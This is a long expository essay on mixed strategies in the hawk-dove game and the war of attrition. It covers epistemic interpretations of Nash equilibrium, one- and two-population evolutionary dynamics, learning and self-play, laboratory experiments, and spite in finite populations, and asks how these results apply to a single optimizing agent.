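In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) adopt the view that each player chooses a definite action rather than randomizing. The mixture, on this view, is the other player's estimate of what that action will be, which they call a conjecture.

For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that both are rational, and knows both conjectures. Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1. Neither player has to know that the other knows these things.

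Hawk-dove illustrates the proof. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might fight and might yield. She knows he is rational, so both actions must be best replies to what he expects of her. This is possible only if he expects her to fight with probability 0.4. Bob therefore thinks Ann might do either, and the same argument shows that she expects him to fight with probability 0.4. If Ann is instead certain that Bob will fight, her only best reply is to yield. Bob knows this, so he must be certain she will yield.

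The conditions therefore allow all three equilibria of the game, including the two in which one player fights and the other yields, so they don't single out 0.4. Even if both conjectures are 0.4, Ann and Bob may both fight, for an expected payoff of −3 each, although both are rational and their beliefs are in equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this reading generally has little predictive content, because it predicts only that each player will use some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In hawk-dove, fighting and yielding are both best replies to a conjecture of 0.4, so neither is ruled out.

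Knowing another player's conjecture is a strong assumption, but Aumann and Brandenburger give an everyday example. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and know what they show, so she knows what he expects of her. Knowing this doesn't settle how she should bargain. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their approach as an account of what players do and believe, with no claim about why players act as they do or how they ought to act.

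With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because their information does. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with an example in which two people play matching pennies while a third chooses between a guaranteed 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. If the coins are fair and independent, the bet is worth only 1.5. But the third player can think each coin is fair and still believe, because of private information, that they will match three times in four. A rational player with that belief values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. Everyone in the example knows everyone else's conjectures, yet the conjectures about individual players don't form an equilibrium.

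Some game theorists think that treating the agent's problem as a best reply to whatever it happens to believe omits relevant information. *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* makes this objection to Kadane and Larkey, who rejected the standard solution concepts as guides to rational play. According to the comment, they ignore the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

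In hawk-dove, that information doesn't settle much. Fighting is rational for a player who expects the other to yield, and yielding is rational for one who expects the other to fight. Both remain possible even if each player knows the other is rational. If nothing distinguishes the players, so that any theory of rational play must recommend the same strategy to both, 0.4 is the only recommendation that neither could gain by ignoring. That is a reasonable argument for *expecting* 0.4 from an opponent who follows the theory. But an agent with that expectation does equally well by fighting or yielding.

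A person who has to write one rule for many people may still want a mixture. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Everyone can follow the same rule of going with a certain probability, while a rule that sends some people and keeps others at home is harder to explain and may seem unfair. Only the rule-writer has this reason to want the mixture, since an individual gains nothing by following the rule once the others do. In hawk-dove, even the rule-writer may prefer to tell everyone to yield, because people would do better on average that way.

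### Nash's population reading

John Nash himself suggested an interpretation in which nobody needs to work out an equilibrium. *Evolutionary stability in quantum games* (Iqbal and Cheon, 2018) quotes a passage from his unpublished doctoral thesis in which the participants needn't be capable of complex reasoning, but gather experience of how well the various pure strategies do. The probabilities in the equilibrium are the "stable average frequency" with which members of a population use each strategy.

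This is close to the evolutionary picture of fixed types, although Nash's participants learn their behaviour from experience instead of inheriting it. It also makes the indifference easier to accept, because when those who fight and those who yield do equally well, nobody has a reason to change or to adopt the population's mixture as a personal rule.

For an optimizing agent that joins this population, 0.4 is information about its opponents. When the agent substitutes 0.4 for q in its calculation, fighting and not fighting have the same expected payoff. If it learns that the real figure is 35%, it should fight every time, even though the equilibrium is still 40%. Osborne and Rubinstein add that anyone who relies on the population interpretation has to specify what keeps the population from settling at a different mix.

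### The same test in the war of attrition

The war of attrition is the same problem with a continuous range of actions. When the prize is worth 4, the stable distribution has each contestant quitting at a constant rate of 1/4 per unit of time. Suppose an agent facing such an opponent plans to wait until time x. It wins with probability 1 − e^(−x/4), so the expected value of the prize is

4(1 − e^(−x/4)).

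The agent's expected loss from waiting is the average time before one side quits, which is also 4(1 − e^(−x/4)). The expected gain and loss cancel, so the expected payoff is zero for every x. For example, an agent that plans to wait 4 units has a 63% chance of a prize worth 4 and waits about 2.53 units on average. Leaving immediately also earns zero, with no variation in the payoff.

If the agent's estimate of its opponent is even slightly different, its best plan is either to leave at once or to stay until the opponent leaves, however long that takes. Suppose it thinks the opponent quits at a constant rate and waits 3 units on average. The agent should then stay, for an expected gain of 1. If the average wait is 5 units, the agent should leave at once, because staying to the end would lose 1 on average. The agent never strictly prefers to draw its waiting time from the stable distribution,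 whatever the opponent's constant quitting rate.

Maynard Smith's stability check doesn't give the agent a reason to play the stable mix either. Mutants that always wait exactly 4 units average −2 against one another, because both pay the full 4 and each has an even chance of winning. The exponential strategy averages about −1.06 against them, so selection removes them. But a single agent that waits 4 units against an exponential opponent earns zero on average, the same as with any other plan.

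The safest choice is again to give way. An agent that leaves immediately can't lose anything, whereas one that draws its waiting time from the stable distribution would lose 4 on average against an opponent that never quits. As in hawk-dove, small private differences can produce a spread of behavior without anyone randomizing. If contestants value the prize slightly differently, those who value it more wait longer, and each has a definite stopping time.

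### What an observer can use the number for

The 0.4 can still be a sensible forecast of one agent's behaviour, even though the agent has no reason to randomize. In the purified game, an observer who knows the range of the private bonuses but not the agent's own bonus should expect it to fight with probability 0.404. An observer who also knows that the agent's bonus is 0.05 should be certain that it will fight. These forecasts differ because the observers have different information, while the agent's plan is the same in both cases.

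Over repeated contests, an agent will appear to randomize if its bonus varies from one contest to the next, but will appear to follow a fixed strategy if the bonus is a permanent part of its goal and its expectations of its opponents don't change.

An observer who wants to use the forecast therefore needs evidence about the agent's expectations as well as its payoffs. If the agent expects its opponents to fight only 20% of the time, it expects a payoff one unit higher from fighting than from not fighting. A private bonus or penalty of at most 0.1 is too small to reverse that difference, so the observer should expect the agent to fight with probability 1.

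## Checking who adjusts to whom: one population, two learners or self-play

Learning or training may lead an agent to fight 40% of the time even if it has no reason to fight at exactly that rate. Whether this happens depends on who adjusts to whom. If two sides adjust separately, the same payoffs and adjustment rule that lead a single population to 40% usually lead one side to always fight and the other to always yield.

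### One pool and two

In the single-pool equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5x), extra Hawks make fighting less rewarding for everyone in the pool, themselves included.

Now suppose there are two populations, Red and Blue, and every contest is between a Red and a Blue. Let x be the share of Hawks among the Reds and y the share among the Blues. A Red's prospects now depend only on y, and a Blue's only on x:

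dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 5x)

Both shares still stay constant if they are exactly 0.4. But extra Hawks among the Reds now make yielding more rewarding for Blues, instead of making fighting less rewarding for Reds. Once more Blues yield, fighting becomes even more rewarding for Reds.

Suppose 45% of Reds and 35% of Blues start as Hawks. A Red then earns 0.25 more by fighting than by yielding, and a Blue earns 0.25 less. The two populations move apart as follows:

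| Hawks among Reds | Hawks among Blues | Hawks overall | Contests that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 22% | 41% | 13% |
| 80% | 8% | 44% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 46% | 3% |

In the limit, every Red is a Hawk and every Blue is a Dove. At the start, an observer counting only total fights would have seen the frequencies of the evolutionarily stable state. If the Reds and Blues had been mixed into one pool, the overall share would have stayed at 40%.

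The point (0.4, 0.4) is a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Close to it, the distance between 0.4 and the average of x and y shrinks as e^(−1.2t), while the difference between x and y grows as e^(1.2t). Two populations with exactly equal shares would therefore approach 0.4 together, but any small difference between them doubles about every 0.58 units of time.

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) prove that the separation occurs under any process in which each side moves towards whichever action currently earns more, not just under the replicator equation. Once one side's share is above 0.4 and the other's is below, the higher share can only rise and the lower can only fall, however fast each side adjusts.

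When both shares start on the same side of 0.4, learning faster can be an advantage or a handicap. If both start below 0.4, both rise, and the faster learner may cross 0.4 first and become the permanent Hawk. If both start above it, both fall, and the faster learner may drop below 0.4 first and become the permanent Dove.

Oprea and colleagues also point out that the one-population model is the two-population model confined to the line x = y. The pure equilibria, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), are off that line, which explains how they could be missing from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account. The direction in which the mixed equilibrium is unstable also leads off the line, so the equilibrium looks stable on it.

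### Contests in which the players have roles

A single population can behave like two if its members can tell which role they are in. Suppose each contest is between the owner of a territory and an intruder, and everyone is an owner half the time. A strategy then has two parts, one for each role.

Selten (1988, first published in 1980) proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* that if two opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be pure, meaning that it prescribes a definite action in each role. A strategy such as "fight with probability 0.4" therefore cannot be an ESS.

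For example, suppose a population fights with probability 0.4 in both roles, and mutants appear that always fight as owners but behave like residents as intruders. Against residents, the mutants earn the usual 1.2, so stability requires residents to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. In the ordinary game, all-Hawk mutants fail to spread because they always fight each other. Here, a mutant owner only ever meets an intruder, which fights with probability 0.4, and any owner earns 1.2 against that intruder. Residents and mutants therefore tie again, and selection does not remove the mutants. If they become more common by chance, owners fight more than 40% of the time, intruders do better by yielding, and the population moves further from the mix.

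Geritz (2011) proves in lecture notes that an ESS of this conditional kind must be a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. A mixed equilibrium can't be strict, because the actions it mixes earn equal payoffs.

The rule "owner fights, intruder yields" is strict. These are the payoffs against a population that follows it:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
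|---|---|---|---|
| Owner fights, intruder yields | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always yield | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fight with probability 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always fight | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Intruder fights, owner yields | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

Nobody is injured, so the average payoff is 2 instead of the mix's 1.2. But the payoffs don't determine which convention a population follows. If everyone else follows the opposite rule, in which intruders fight and owners yield, that rule also earns 2, and departing from it reduces the payoff by just as much.

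An optimizing agent has a much better reason to follow a convention like this than to play the stable mix. If it expects its opponents to follow the owner rule, it loses 2 by yielding as an owner and 3 by fighting as an intruder. It needs to know which convention its opponents follow, and the payoff table doesn't contain that information.

Roles can also produce patterns other than one Hawk and one Dove. Selten's result allows players to be uncertain of the opponent's role. Suppose everyone has one of three ranks, opponents always have different ranks, all pairs of ranks are equally likely, and each player sees only its own rank. The rule is that the top rank fights and the other two yield. A top-ranked player always meets a Dove, so it should fight. A player of either lower rank meets a Hawk half the time, which is more than 40%, so it should yield. This rule is also strict, and it produces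 33% Hawks overall, compared with 50% under the owner rule.

In classical game theory, such a rule is called a correlated equilibrium. A chance event gives each player a private recommendation, and no player gains by ignoring its own. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, when roles don't affect the payoffs, the stable outcomes in Selten's model are exactly the correlated equilibria that are symmetric and strict. So a biologist's stable convention and a rational player's best reply to a shared signal coincide here, though they don't for the 0.4 mix.

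The zoologist Grafen argues that if winning contests is a large part of reproductive success, selection won't make an individual respect a convention based on an asymmetry that always makes it the loser. In the table above, even a permanent intruder does better by yielding (0) than by fighting an owner (−3), but the −3 assumes that an injury subtracts 10 from its payoff. Part of the harm from an injury is that it reduces an animal's chances in later contests, and a permanent loser has few chances to protect. If an injury subtracted only 3, the intruder would earn 0.5 by fighting an owner and would stop yielding. Before applying the owner rule to one agent, it is worth checking whether the agent is ever the owner and, if it isn't, whether its payoffs still hold.

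### Roles in the war of attrition

An ownership convention is less secure when contestants compete by waiting. With V = 4, suppose owners plan to wait 5 units and intruders leave at once. An intruder would lose 5 by waiting long enough to win a prize worth 4, so it does best to leave, and the owner gets 4 without waiting. An owner that planned to wait only 1 unit would also get 4, because the intruder leaves before learning how long the owner would have waited. Selection therefore does not keep owners' planned waits long. If they drift down to 3, an intruder that waits slightly longer gains almost 1.

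Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, use "reserve strategy" to mean what an animal does when it actually fights. They find that either convention can be stable, but only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough. The hawk-dove version avoids this problem, because an owner loses half the prize as soon as it turns Dove.

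Asymmetry is more durable when contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, study contests between two classes of animal that can tell each other apart, perhaps only by colour. Even if valuations have the same distribution in both classes, there is a continuum of equilibria, from the symmetric one to some in which one class almost always wins. These equilibria are evolutionarily stable because any contestant that departs from one does worse. The extreme case, in which one class never concedes and the other always does, is not stable, for the reason just given.

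Suppose valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 8 in both classes. In the symmetric equilibrium, a contestant that values the prize at 4 waits about 1.5 units. In one of the asymmetric equilibria, such a contestant waits only 0.26 units if it is in the passive class and 3.9 if it is in the aggressive class. The passive class still wins about 18% of contests, because some of its members value the prize much more than their opponents do. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that pecking orders might arise this way, with lower-ranked contestants occasionally mounting serious challenges.

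They also found that only one equilibrium remains if there is some chance that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in. When both classes have the same distribution of valuations, that equilibrium is the symmetric one.

When the two sides differ, a small chance of meeting an opponent who never quits can end most contests immediately. Suppose the prize is worth 8 to Ann and 4 to Bob, both know this, and each has a 1% chance of being someone who never quits. To keep each other indifferent while they wait, Ann must quit at a rate of 1/4 and Bob at a rate of 1/8. After 18.4 units of time, the chance that Ann is still there has fallen to 1%, so if she is, she must be the kind who never quits. An ordinary Bob then has no reason to stay, so the chance that Bob is still there must also have fallen to 1%. But at his slower rate it would have fallen only to 10%. Both can reach 1% together only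 if Bob quits at the very start with probability 90%.

If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of being a stubborn type who never quits, Bob leaves at the start 99.9% of the time, so Ann almost always wins. The economist David Myatt has studied this "instant exit" by the weaker side in contests with private valuations. Without the stubborn types, the mixed equilibrium has Ann quitting twice as fast as Bob although the prize is worth twice as much to her, and a tiny doubt about the opponent is enough to overturn that strange prediction.

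### When one learner follows the replicator equation

The equations for Reds and Blues can also describe two individuals who learn from experience, with x and y as their probabilities of fighting. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed this in 1997 for a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the better an action turns out, the more likely the learner becomes to repeat it.

We rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that −3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. After each contest, the learner takes the action it just used and moves that action's probability towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance, equal to the payoff times a small step size s. If x is 0.45, s is 0.1 and the learner fights a Dove, for a payoff of 1, x rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.55, to 0.505.

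Let h and d be the average rescaled payoffs from fighting and yielding. The learner fights with probability x, which raises x by sh(1 − x) on average, and yields with probability 1 − x, which lowers x by sdx. The expected change is

x · sh(1 − x) − (1 − x) · sdx = s x(1 − x)(h − d).

This is the replicator equation with a different unit of time. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learner's path stays close to the path the equation predicts over any fixed stretch of time if the steps are small enough. With larger steps, or over a very long time, luck matters more. The rule reinforces whatever the learner does, so a run of tolerable outcomes can lock in an action even though the other would have given better results.

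Not every learning rule has this form. A common method in machine learning converts an internal score into a probability and adjusts the score by gradient ascent, changing it in whichever direction raises the expected payoff. For two actions, this gives dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(2 − 5y). When the learner is nearly certain of its action, it changes more slowly than it would under the replicator equation, but in the same direction, so two such learners that start at 0.45 and 0.35 also separate. This analysis doesn't cover a learner that tries to steer the other's learning.

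What happens to one learning agent therefore depends on its opponents:

- If it keeps meeting one other learner, each responds to the other and 0.4 is a saddle.
- If it meets a large population whose behaviour doesn't respond to it, y is a constant. At y = 0.35 the agent learns to fight every time, and at y = 0.45 it learns always to yield. At exactly 0.4 there is no pull in either direction, and x stays where it started apart from chance wandering.
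- If its opponents are always at its own current probability, it moves towards 0.4.

A single agent seldom meets the last condition in ordinary life, but a common method of training AI systems can create it.

### Training against oneself

In self-play, developers train a policy against copies of itself. A policy here is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Suppose that each update holds the opponent's probability of fighting fixed at y, and moves the policy a little towards the better action at the replicator rate, x(1 − x)(2 − 5y). The opponent then receives the updated policy, so y equals x again before the next update. Substituting x for y gives

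dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5x),

which is the one-population equation. The policy approaches 0.4 although there is no population and nothing reproduces.

This depends on holding the opponent fixed during the update. When both copies fight with probability x, each earns 2 − 5x² on average. A training method that accounted for both copies changing together would therefore lower x to zero, where each copy earns 2. At x = 0.4, the ordinary method leaves x unchanged, but the joint method would keep lowering it, because moving to 0.39 would earn each copy about 0.04 more. So a policy "trained by self-play" could fight 40% of the time or never, depending on which method was used.

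The size of the updates matters too. If each new version is the best reply to the previous one, a version that always yields is followed by one that always fights, and the two keep alternating forever. If each version is instead a best reply to the average of all earlier versions, the share of versions that fight approaches 40%. But every version after the first either always fights or always yields, including the one the developers keep at the end.

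Self-play can also lead to the owner rule. If the policy can observe whether it is the owner or the intruder, it can learn a separate probability for each role. If an update for one role doesn't change the probability for the other, the two probabilities follow the equations for Reds and Blues, and a small initial difference between them grows. The one-population forecast therefore requires not only shared parameters but also a policy that can't tell the two sides apart.

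The result of training also does not carry over to opponents the policy meets afterwards. A policy that stops learning when its probability of fighting is 0.4 will fight 40% of the time even against an opponent that always fights. It will lose an average of 1.2 per contest, which it could avoid by always yielding. If two policies leave self-play with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 and keep learning against each other, those probabilities will move further apart.

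### What people do in the laboratory

Oprea and colleagues tested the one-population and two-population predictions on students in eight sessions, seven with 12 participants and one with 10. They set the prize at 12 and the injury cost at 18, and added 3 to every payoff. Two Hawks therefore got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 15 and the Dove got 3. The stable mix for these payoffs is two-thirds Hawk.

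Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer assigned everyone a random starting action, and participants could then switch as often as they liked while watching their payoffs change. For ten periods, each person played against everyone else at once and earned the average payoff. For the other ten, each played only against the opposite half of the group. The screen looked the same in both cases, and nobody told the participants which applied.

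By the end of a period, according to the fitted trends, the results were:

| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants playing Hawk | 69% | 58% |
| Difference between the two halves | 23 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

In the one-population case, chance alone would produce a difference of about 21 points between the halves. The 60-point difference arose among the same people in the same halves, after an unannounced change in matching. It arose even though full separation pays one side five times as much as the other, and half the participants would have been better off preventing it.

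The starting actions were random, which made it possible to test their effect on the outcome. In 19 cases, they put the halves on opposite sides of two-thirds, and the more hawkish half was the one that had ended the previous period as Hawks. That half ended as Hawks again in 17 of those cases. In another 20 cases, the random start reversed the halves, and the earlier pattern returned in only 9. The starting point therefore affected the outcome, but people's memory of the previous period seems to have mattered too.

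This is good evidence that the matching affects how people adjust, but two features of the experiment limit what it implies for one agent. First, participants got immediate feedback averaged over many opponents, which removes most of the luck from learning. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds, two-population groups came within one player of a pure equilibrium in just 14% of cases. Second, individuals in the one-population periods mostly specialized in one action instead of randomizing.

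Real opponents may come partly from an agent's own group and partly from outside it. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, give encounters with the other group a weight k and encounters within the group a weight 1 − k. In the standard example, the equation for the Reds becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5[(1 − k)x + ky]),

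and the Blues have the same equation with x and y exchanged. Near 0.4, the difference between the groups changes at a rate of 1.2(2k − 1) times its size. It shrinks if k is below one half and grows if k is above it, so the mix is stable as long as members meet their own group more than the other.

With these payoffs, the groups separate fully only when k is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the model has an outcome that neither of the simpler models has. At k = 0.55, for example, one group always yields and the other settles at 89% Hawk, because the Hawks meet one another often enough that a few members of their group do just as well by yielding.

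Benndorf and colleagues tested the theory on 144 participants, using the payoffs from Oprea and colleagues. Each of the six sessions had two groups of 12, and everyone played at six values of k for 210 seconds each. With k at 0, 0.2 or 0.4, the groups' Hawk shares differed by at most 13 percentage points during the last minute. With k at 1, the average difference was 93 points. At 0.6, where the theory predicts that one group always fights and the other does one time in six, the groups separated somewhat in three sessions and stayed close to the mix in the other three. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later tested 48 variants of such coupled games and again largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

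The 2016 participants fought less than the theory predicted when it predicted a mix, and separated less completely when it predicted separation. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) shows that a model in which people sometimes choose the worse action by mistake predicts both deviations. Such mistakes pull behaviour towards an even split, so they lower a predicted two-thirds and would raise the 40% predicted in the standard example.

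Mistakes may be only part of the explanation. Even with k at 1, the groups that had become Doves still played Hawk up to nearly 20% of the time, while the Hawk groups hardly ever played Dove. Benndorf and colleagues think some participants foresaw that their group would end up with the lowest payoff and kept playing Hawk at a loss, hoping to push play towards the other equilibrium. With k at 0.8, the groups in some sessions did switch roles several times. A learner that only moves towards whichever action currently has the higher payoff would never deliberately accept such a loss.

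## Checking what is being maximized: offspring, relative standing or the agent's own goal

In the examples so far, a payoff of 4 has sometimes meant extra offspring and sometimes progress towards a goal. Mixing the two meanings is harmless as long as selection and deliberate choice favour the same strategies, which they often do. But selection favours individuals that do better than others, while an optimizing agent may care only about its own total. In a small group, this difference can move the stable mix from 40% Hawk to 100% Hawk.

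### Where selection and choice agree

Every ESS is a best reply to itself, so an optimizing agent whose opponents all play an ESS can't do better than to play it too. A rational agent never plays a strictly dominated strategy, which is one that earns less than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. The mathematician Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that selection, as modeled by the replicator dynamics, also eliminates all such strategies, provided that every strategy is present at the start.

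The argument is short when one pure strategy dominates another. Suppose some Doves, called Peacocks, waste half a unit of payoff on display in every contest. A Peacock always gets 0.5 less than a Dove, so under the replicator equation the ratio of Peacocks to Doves shrinks as e^(−0.5t), halving about every 1.4 units of time, however many Hawks there are.

The starting condition matters because selection can only act on strategies already in use. If the injury cost were 2 instead of 10, Hawk would strictly dominate Dove, but a population with no Hawks would stay all Dove. An optimizing agent that knows the payoffs can choose an action that nobody has tried.

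### How dominated strategies can survive

A strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Selection is less reliable at removing weakly dominated strategies. Hawk-dove provides an example if we add a simplified version of Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator, which shares with Doves and other Retaliators but fights back against Hawks. Dove and Retaliator earn the same as each other except against a Hawk, when Dove earns 0 and Retaliator earns −3, so Dove weakly dominates Retaliator.

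Suppose the population starts with 10% Hawks, 10% Doves and 80% Retaliators. The Hawks mostly meet Retaliators, so they soon die out. Retaliators lose ground to Doves only while Hawks remain to fight. Once the Hawks are gone, the population stays at about 88% Retaliators and 12% Doves, apart from chance drift.

A weakly dominated strategy cannot be an ESS, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found games in which the replicator dynamics almost always lead to an outcome that includes one. An optimizing agent has a reason to avoid such a strategy even when selection no longer acts against it. For example, an agent that thinks there is a 1% chance its next opponent is a Hawk expects to earn 0.03 less as a Retaliator than as a Dove, provided opponents can't tell the two apart in advance.

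Strictly dominated strategies can survive if individuals revise their behaviour by some rule other than the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) prove in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that, for any rule that meets four mild conditions, there are games in which this happens. The conditions are that behaviour changes smoothly with payoffs, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow, the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy gains users when it is the best reply.

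One of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples starts from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Individuals compare their current strategy with the alternatives and switch at a rate proportional to the improvement in payoff, and the population cycles forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, Twin, with the same payoffs as Scissors, and the two become equally common. Finally, they subtract a small amount from all of Twin's payoffs, so that Scissors strictly dominates it. They show that, from most starting points, this "feeble twin" never dies out and its share keeps returning to more than one sixth of the population.

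Twin survives because it does well whenever Scissors does, so people abandoning worse strategies move to both. Few people already using Twin switch to Scissors before the cycle moves on, because they would gain so little. If the population came to rest, even crude rules like this one would lead people to the best strategy. A single large population playing hawk-dove does come to rest, so Peacocks would die out there under every rule that meets the four conditions.

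Hofbauer and Sandholm don't expect anyone to knowingly play a dominated strategy. They argue that people in large, complicated games may be unable to make all the comparisons needed to recognize one. An optimizing agent that knows the payoff table can make those comparisons.

The standard rules based purely on imitation eliminate any pure strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that this depends on how people choose whom to imitate. Suppose each person occasionally looks at three others, picks at random from the list of strategies those three are using, and adopts the one picked with a probability that depends on its payoff. If two of the three use the same strategy, the third person's strategy has a one-in-two chance of being picked instead of one in three, which favours whichever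 strategy is rarer. If people adopt the worse of two strategies 90% as readily as the better one, the worse strategy settles at about 39% of the population. It would disappear if they looked at only one other person each time. A stable share of 39% is therefore not evidence that a strategy is worth playing without knowing how people came to adopt it.

### Doing well and doing better than others

In a very large population, one individual can't noticeably affect the average payoff that the replicator equation compares it with, so it can get ahead only by raising its own payoff. In a small population, it can also get ahead by lowering the payoffs of others.

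Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of an ESS to finite populations. He found that an ESS player in such a population is "spiteful", meaning that it acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as raise its own, and that the spite is stronger in smaller populations. Biologists often use the word more narrowly. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* describes a spiteful individual as one that harms itself in order to harm another more. The same letter to *Nature* mentions Verner's suggestion that animals may defend more territory than is best for them because doing so keeps limited resources from others.

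To find the finite-population version of the 0.4 mix, suppose there are N players who meet in random pairs. All but one of them fight with probability s, and a single mutant fights slightly more often. When the mutant fights instead of yielding:

- The mutant's own expected payoff changes by 2 − 5s, as before.
- An opponent that yields loses 2, because it gets nothing instead of half the prize. An opponent that fights loses 7, because it gets −3 instead of 4. The average loss is 2(1 − s) + 7s = 2 + 5s.
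- Each of the N − 1 residents is equally likely to be the opponent, so the average resident loses (2 + 5s)/(N − 1).

The mutant's lead over the average resident therefore changes by

2 − 5s + (2 + 5s)/(N − 1).

This is zero when s = 0.4 × N/(N − 2). For a prize V and an injury cost C, the same steps give s = (V/C) × N/(N − 2). If the formula gives a value above 1, the stable strategy is to fight every time.

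| Number of players | Stable probability of playing Hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.2 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | −3 |

Setting the lead to zero shows only that a lone mutant can't get ahead of the residents. Schaffer proved that, in games with two pure strategies, a mixed ESS also resists any number of mutants of a single type. In the standard example, if M mutants fight with probability p, the residents' average payoff exceeds the mutants' by 5(M − 1)(p − s)²/(N − 1), which is positive when M ≥ 2 and p differs from s.

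An agent that cares only about its own total has no reason to follow this strategy. In a group of ten where the other nine fight half the time, it earns 1 by always yielding and 0.5 by always fighting, so it should always yield. An agent that cares only about its lead over the others is indifferent, because the other nine also average 1 if it yields and 0.5 if it fights. Fighting lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and its opponent's by 4.5, which averages 0.5 across the nine.

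With two players, Hawk is the better strategy for relative standing, however large the injury cost C is. A player that yields to a Hawk gets 0 while the Hawk gets 4, so it falls 4 behind. If it fights, both expect −3 and neither is ahead on average. Each player is equally likely to be injured, so C cancels out of the comparison. A player that cared about its own total would yield to a Hawk, since 0 is better than −3.

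The factor N/(N − 2) also appears in the war of attrition. A player now also benefits from waiting one more instant because this makes the opponent wait too and may deprive it of the prize. The same calculation as above gives an average planned wait of V × N/(N − 2), which is 5 units when V = 4 and N = 10. The average contest then lasts 2.5 units, so the two contestants together lose 5 while competing for a prize worth 4. With only two players, each loses as much as the other by waiting, so a player that cares only about relative standing never quits.

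Economists have found similar effects in other contests. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, players who must pay to enter do so more often and put in more effort under the finite-population ESS than in the Nash equilibrium. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's definition to small groups, such as neighbouring countries, that can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. With evolutionarily stable preferences, the players reject some peaceful divisions they would accept in a Nash equilibrium.

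Even with few players, these results apply to an optimizing agent only if it cares about being ahead or needs to be ahead to get what it does care about. For example, a bidder for a contract that goes to the best performer may gain by damaging a rival's work, even if its own work suffers somewhat. It would have no such reason to do this if it were paid for its work on its own merits.

### Replacing offspring with the agent's own goal

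Maynard Smith and Parker start by assuming that behaviour will evolve to maximize individual fitness. In hawk-dove, V is therefore the amount by which the prize raises an animal's reproductive success, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that V needs a different interpretation outside biology. A designed agent's payoffs should instead be its utilities, numbers that represent how much it prefers each outcome given its goal. Relabelling an animal's payoffs as an agent's utilities would mean assuming that the agent values food, sharing and injury in the same proportions as the animal.

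Suppose somebody starts with the standard table and then asks what each outcome would mean for a particular agent's goal. Even one correction can greatly change how willing the agent is to fight:

| What is true of the agent's goal | Change to the table | Chance of facing a Hawk above which the agent should yield |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the standard payoffs | None | 40% |
| Half the prize is nearly as useful as all of it | Sharing is worth 3.5 instead of 2 | 14% |
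| An injury would end a much larger project | C is 100 | 4% |
| Damage is cheap to repair | C is 3 | None: the agent should always fight |

The value of sharing needs its own estimate, because half a prize may not be worth half as much to the agent. The agent's attitude to risk also matters. The −3 for a fight is the average of winning 4 and losing 10, and it is correct only if the agent regards an even chance of those outcomes as equivalent to a certain −3. The opponent's payoffs need separate estimates, because its behavior depends on its own goal and expectations.

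Utilities also lack the common scale that lets biologists average fitness across a population. Two extra offspring count equally in the next generation whether a Hawk or a Dove produces them. Doubling every number in one agent's payoff table changes none of its choices, but it would change the population's average payoff and therefore the replicator equation's prediction. Calculating a mutant's lead over its rivals has the same problem. Both calculations need a quantity that can be compared between agents, such as money or market share, and a reason to think that this quantity determines which strategies spread.

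A Nash equilibrium doesn't require comparing payoffs between players, because each player judges its replies by its own utilities. The Nash equilibrium part of an ESS result can carry over to designed agents once somebody has re-estimated the payoffs for both agents, but the argument that selection will restore the equilibrium after a disturbance does not.

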